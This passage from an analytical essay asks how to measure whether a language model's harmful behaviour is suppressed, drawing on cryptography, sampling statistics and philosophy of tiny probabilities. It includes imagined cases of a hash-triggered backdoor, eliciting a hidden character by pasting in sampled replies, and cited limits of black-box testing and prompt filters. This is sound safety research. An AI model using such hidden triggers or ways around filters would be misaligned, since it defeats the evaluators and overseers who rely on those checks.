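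Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break, but no algorithm defines usefulness for AI outputs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), which aims to give AI systems cryptographic-style definitions, therefore has to assume a rule that decides whether an output is helpful and harmless. It pairs its security test with a test of "completeness", meaning that the system does its job when nobody is attacking it. A budget claim needs a similar test, because a model could suppress any behavior by refusing every request.

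Moderate errors in α matter little. Shannon worried that nobody can check an enemy's starting probabilities, but concluded that only extreme errors matter because the theory uses logarithms. A thousandfold error in α changes the deficit by 6.9 nats, or 1.4 sentences at β = 5. Estimates of α may well contain extreme errors, however, since the estimates for the two Llama 2 stand-ins differ by more than 70 orders of magnitude.

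### Effort without success

Without a hardness assumption, AI companies and government testing bodies report testing effort. Their safety documents from 2025 and 2026 often state how many hours specialists spent attacking a model's safeguards and whether they found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests. This is a kind of budget claim, but it usually covers only the testers' time. It also applies only to the attackers who took part, whereas S concerns the best possible attacker.

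Random sampling gives a firmer result, but only about the prompt sampled. If none of n sampled replies to a prompt is harmful, the Clopper–Pearson method that Nazeri and colleagues describe puts an upper limit of about 5.3/n on the chance of a harmful reply, at 99% confidence. That limit is about half a percent for a thousand replies and 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ for a billion. Even finding no harmful replies to a thousand prompts sets no such limit for a new prompt written by a more skilled attacker.

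Villa and colleagues recall that designers of early modern ciphers argued informally for their ciphers' security, and people considered a cipher secure until someone broke it. Failed attacks are decent evidence of security when the attackers are numerous and skilled and have a reason to publish what they find. A few weeks of private testing before a language model's release is much weaker evidence than decades of public attempts to factor large numbers.

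### Ignoring tiny chances

Even a well-supported bound leaves some chance of failure, and philosophers disagree about whether we may treat a small enough chance as zero. In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot argued that probability theory applies to the physical world only if we do. A perfect cone could in principle balance on its tip, but this is so improbable that we call it physically impossible. In the twentieth century, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed that people could disregard a chance of one in a million in their own lives, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth, and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos.

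Borel's thresholds fall as the scale grows because a larger scale gives an event more opportunities to happen. If a language model answers a billion queries a day, a behavior at Borel's human threshold of one in a million appears about a thousand times daily, so that threshold is too high for a large service. At the same volume, a behavior with a 10⁻¹⁵ chance per query would have about a 0.04% chance of appearing in a year. The threshold also has to apply to the whole behavior and not to single strings, because the probability of a particular 200-token reply, even an ordinary one, can be below Borel's cosmic limit.

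Cournot and Borel were also writing about events that nobody is trying to bring about. But an attacker chooses the prompt to produce the behavior, rather than drawing prompts at random.

The more recent dispute is about how to weigh very unlikely outcomes when the stakes are high. Ordinary decision theory multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value, so a large enough harm can outweigh any small probability. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However little the victim believes the stranger, the stranger can raise the promised reward until handing over the wallet looks like the better bet. Philosophers such as Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton conclude that it is reasonable to ignore probabilities below some threshold.

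Hayden Wilkinson, among others, has defended the opposite view, that a tiny chance of something sufficiently valuable can be better than a certainty of something modest. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard this view is to avoid. Suppose someone trades a sure benefit for a slightly less likely but far larger one, and keeps making trades of this kind. Each trade looks sensible, but enough of them lead to a gamble that almost certainly yields nothing. Anyone who still prefers the sure benefit must either hold that in at least one trade a minute loss of probability outweighs an enormous gain, or give up the assumption that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

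For language models this dispute matters less than one might expect, because a very small calculated probability is seldom the whole risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that the argument behind a tiny probability may itself be wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of disaster per year, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation rests on a mistake and the real figure is 1%. The overall chance is then about 10⁻⁵, a trillion times the calculated figure. People would therefore do better to look for such a mistake, whether or not they discount small chances.

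### Four cases

The table applies the three standards to four imagined models. For the budget column, "suppressed" means a success chance of at most 1%.

| Model | Removal | Reachability | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character with a weight of 10⁻⁹ and 20 nats of evidence per sentence | Not suppressed | Not suppressed | Not suppressed, even for two-sentence prompts |
| Ignores its prompt, with a chance of 10⁻³⁰ of a bad sentence | Depends on the reading | Suppressed | Suppressed up to about 10²⁸ sentences of output |
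| Character with a weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ and 5 nats per sentence | Not suppressed | Suppressed for now | Suppressed for prompts of one million tokens, not for ten million |
| Short trigger that nobody can compute | Not suppressed | Suppressed | Suppressed up to about 10⁷⁵ guesses |

Two sentences in the style of the one-in-a-billion character are enough to bring it out, so almost any attacker who can guess the style will succeed. An attacker who can't guess it can wait a few days for a busy service to produce a reply from the character by chance, then paste that reply in as a prompt. The removal standard gives the right answer here, but it would give the same answer if the character's weight were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

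The model that ignores its prompt produces the behavior with positive probability, but the behavior is not promptable, so whether it counts as removed depends on which of the two readings one adopts. The chance of seeing it depends only on how much text the model writes. At a billion replies a day of 20 sentences each, the model writes about 7 × 10¹² sentences a year, and the chance that even one is bad is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. It is hard to see what anyone would gain by calling this model unsafe. But establishing so low a probability by sampling would take about 5 × 10³⁰ clean sentences, so a developer would need some other reason to believe it, such as an understanding of how the model computes its output.

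Suppose a character can be elicited only by a prompt longer than the context window, because no sentence ever supplies more than 5 nats of evidence for it and the rest of the model never misbehaves. The window is then the only obstacle. If it grew to ten million tokens, sending the prompt would cost less than $200 at the rate OpenAI now charges for long inputs to GPT-6 Astra. The claim that the character is suppressed would go from true to false, even if the character's weight stayed the same.

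Supporters of the removal standard can fairly say that they warned about this. Under the budget standard, their warning means in practice that a claim naming a million tokens lapses when the context window grows, and the developer has to test the model again. Retesting works for a company that runs its own model, but less well for published weights, since other people may extend the window without telling the developer. In a real model, nobody could confirm the assumption that each sentence supplies at most 5 nats.

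Suppose a model misbehaves whenever its prompt has one particular SHA-256 hash. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 10⁸¹ prompts of 15 tokens. If the hash behaves like a random number, roughly 11,000 of them trigger the misbehavior. A single line of text can therefore prompt the behavior, but finding such a line would take about 10⁷⁷ guesses on average.

Of the four cases, the comparison with cryptography holds best for this one, because the claim rests on a hardness assumption that experts have tested for years. But someone who built in the trigger and kept a copy needs only one query to produce the behavior, so a claim about an attacker's query budget has to specify what the attacker knows.

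Computationally hard problems can also make a model harder to defend. If finding a model's trigger requires solving such a problem, a tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the model from one with no trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits on this kind of testing, partly from standard cryptographic assumptions. It cautions that these limits hold for specially constructed worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it guards cannot always recognize harmful prompts, assuming that time-lock puzzles (problems that take a set amount of computation to solve) exist.
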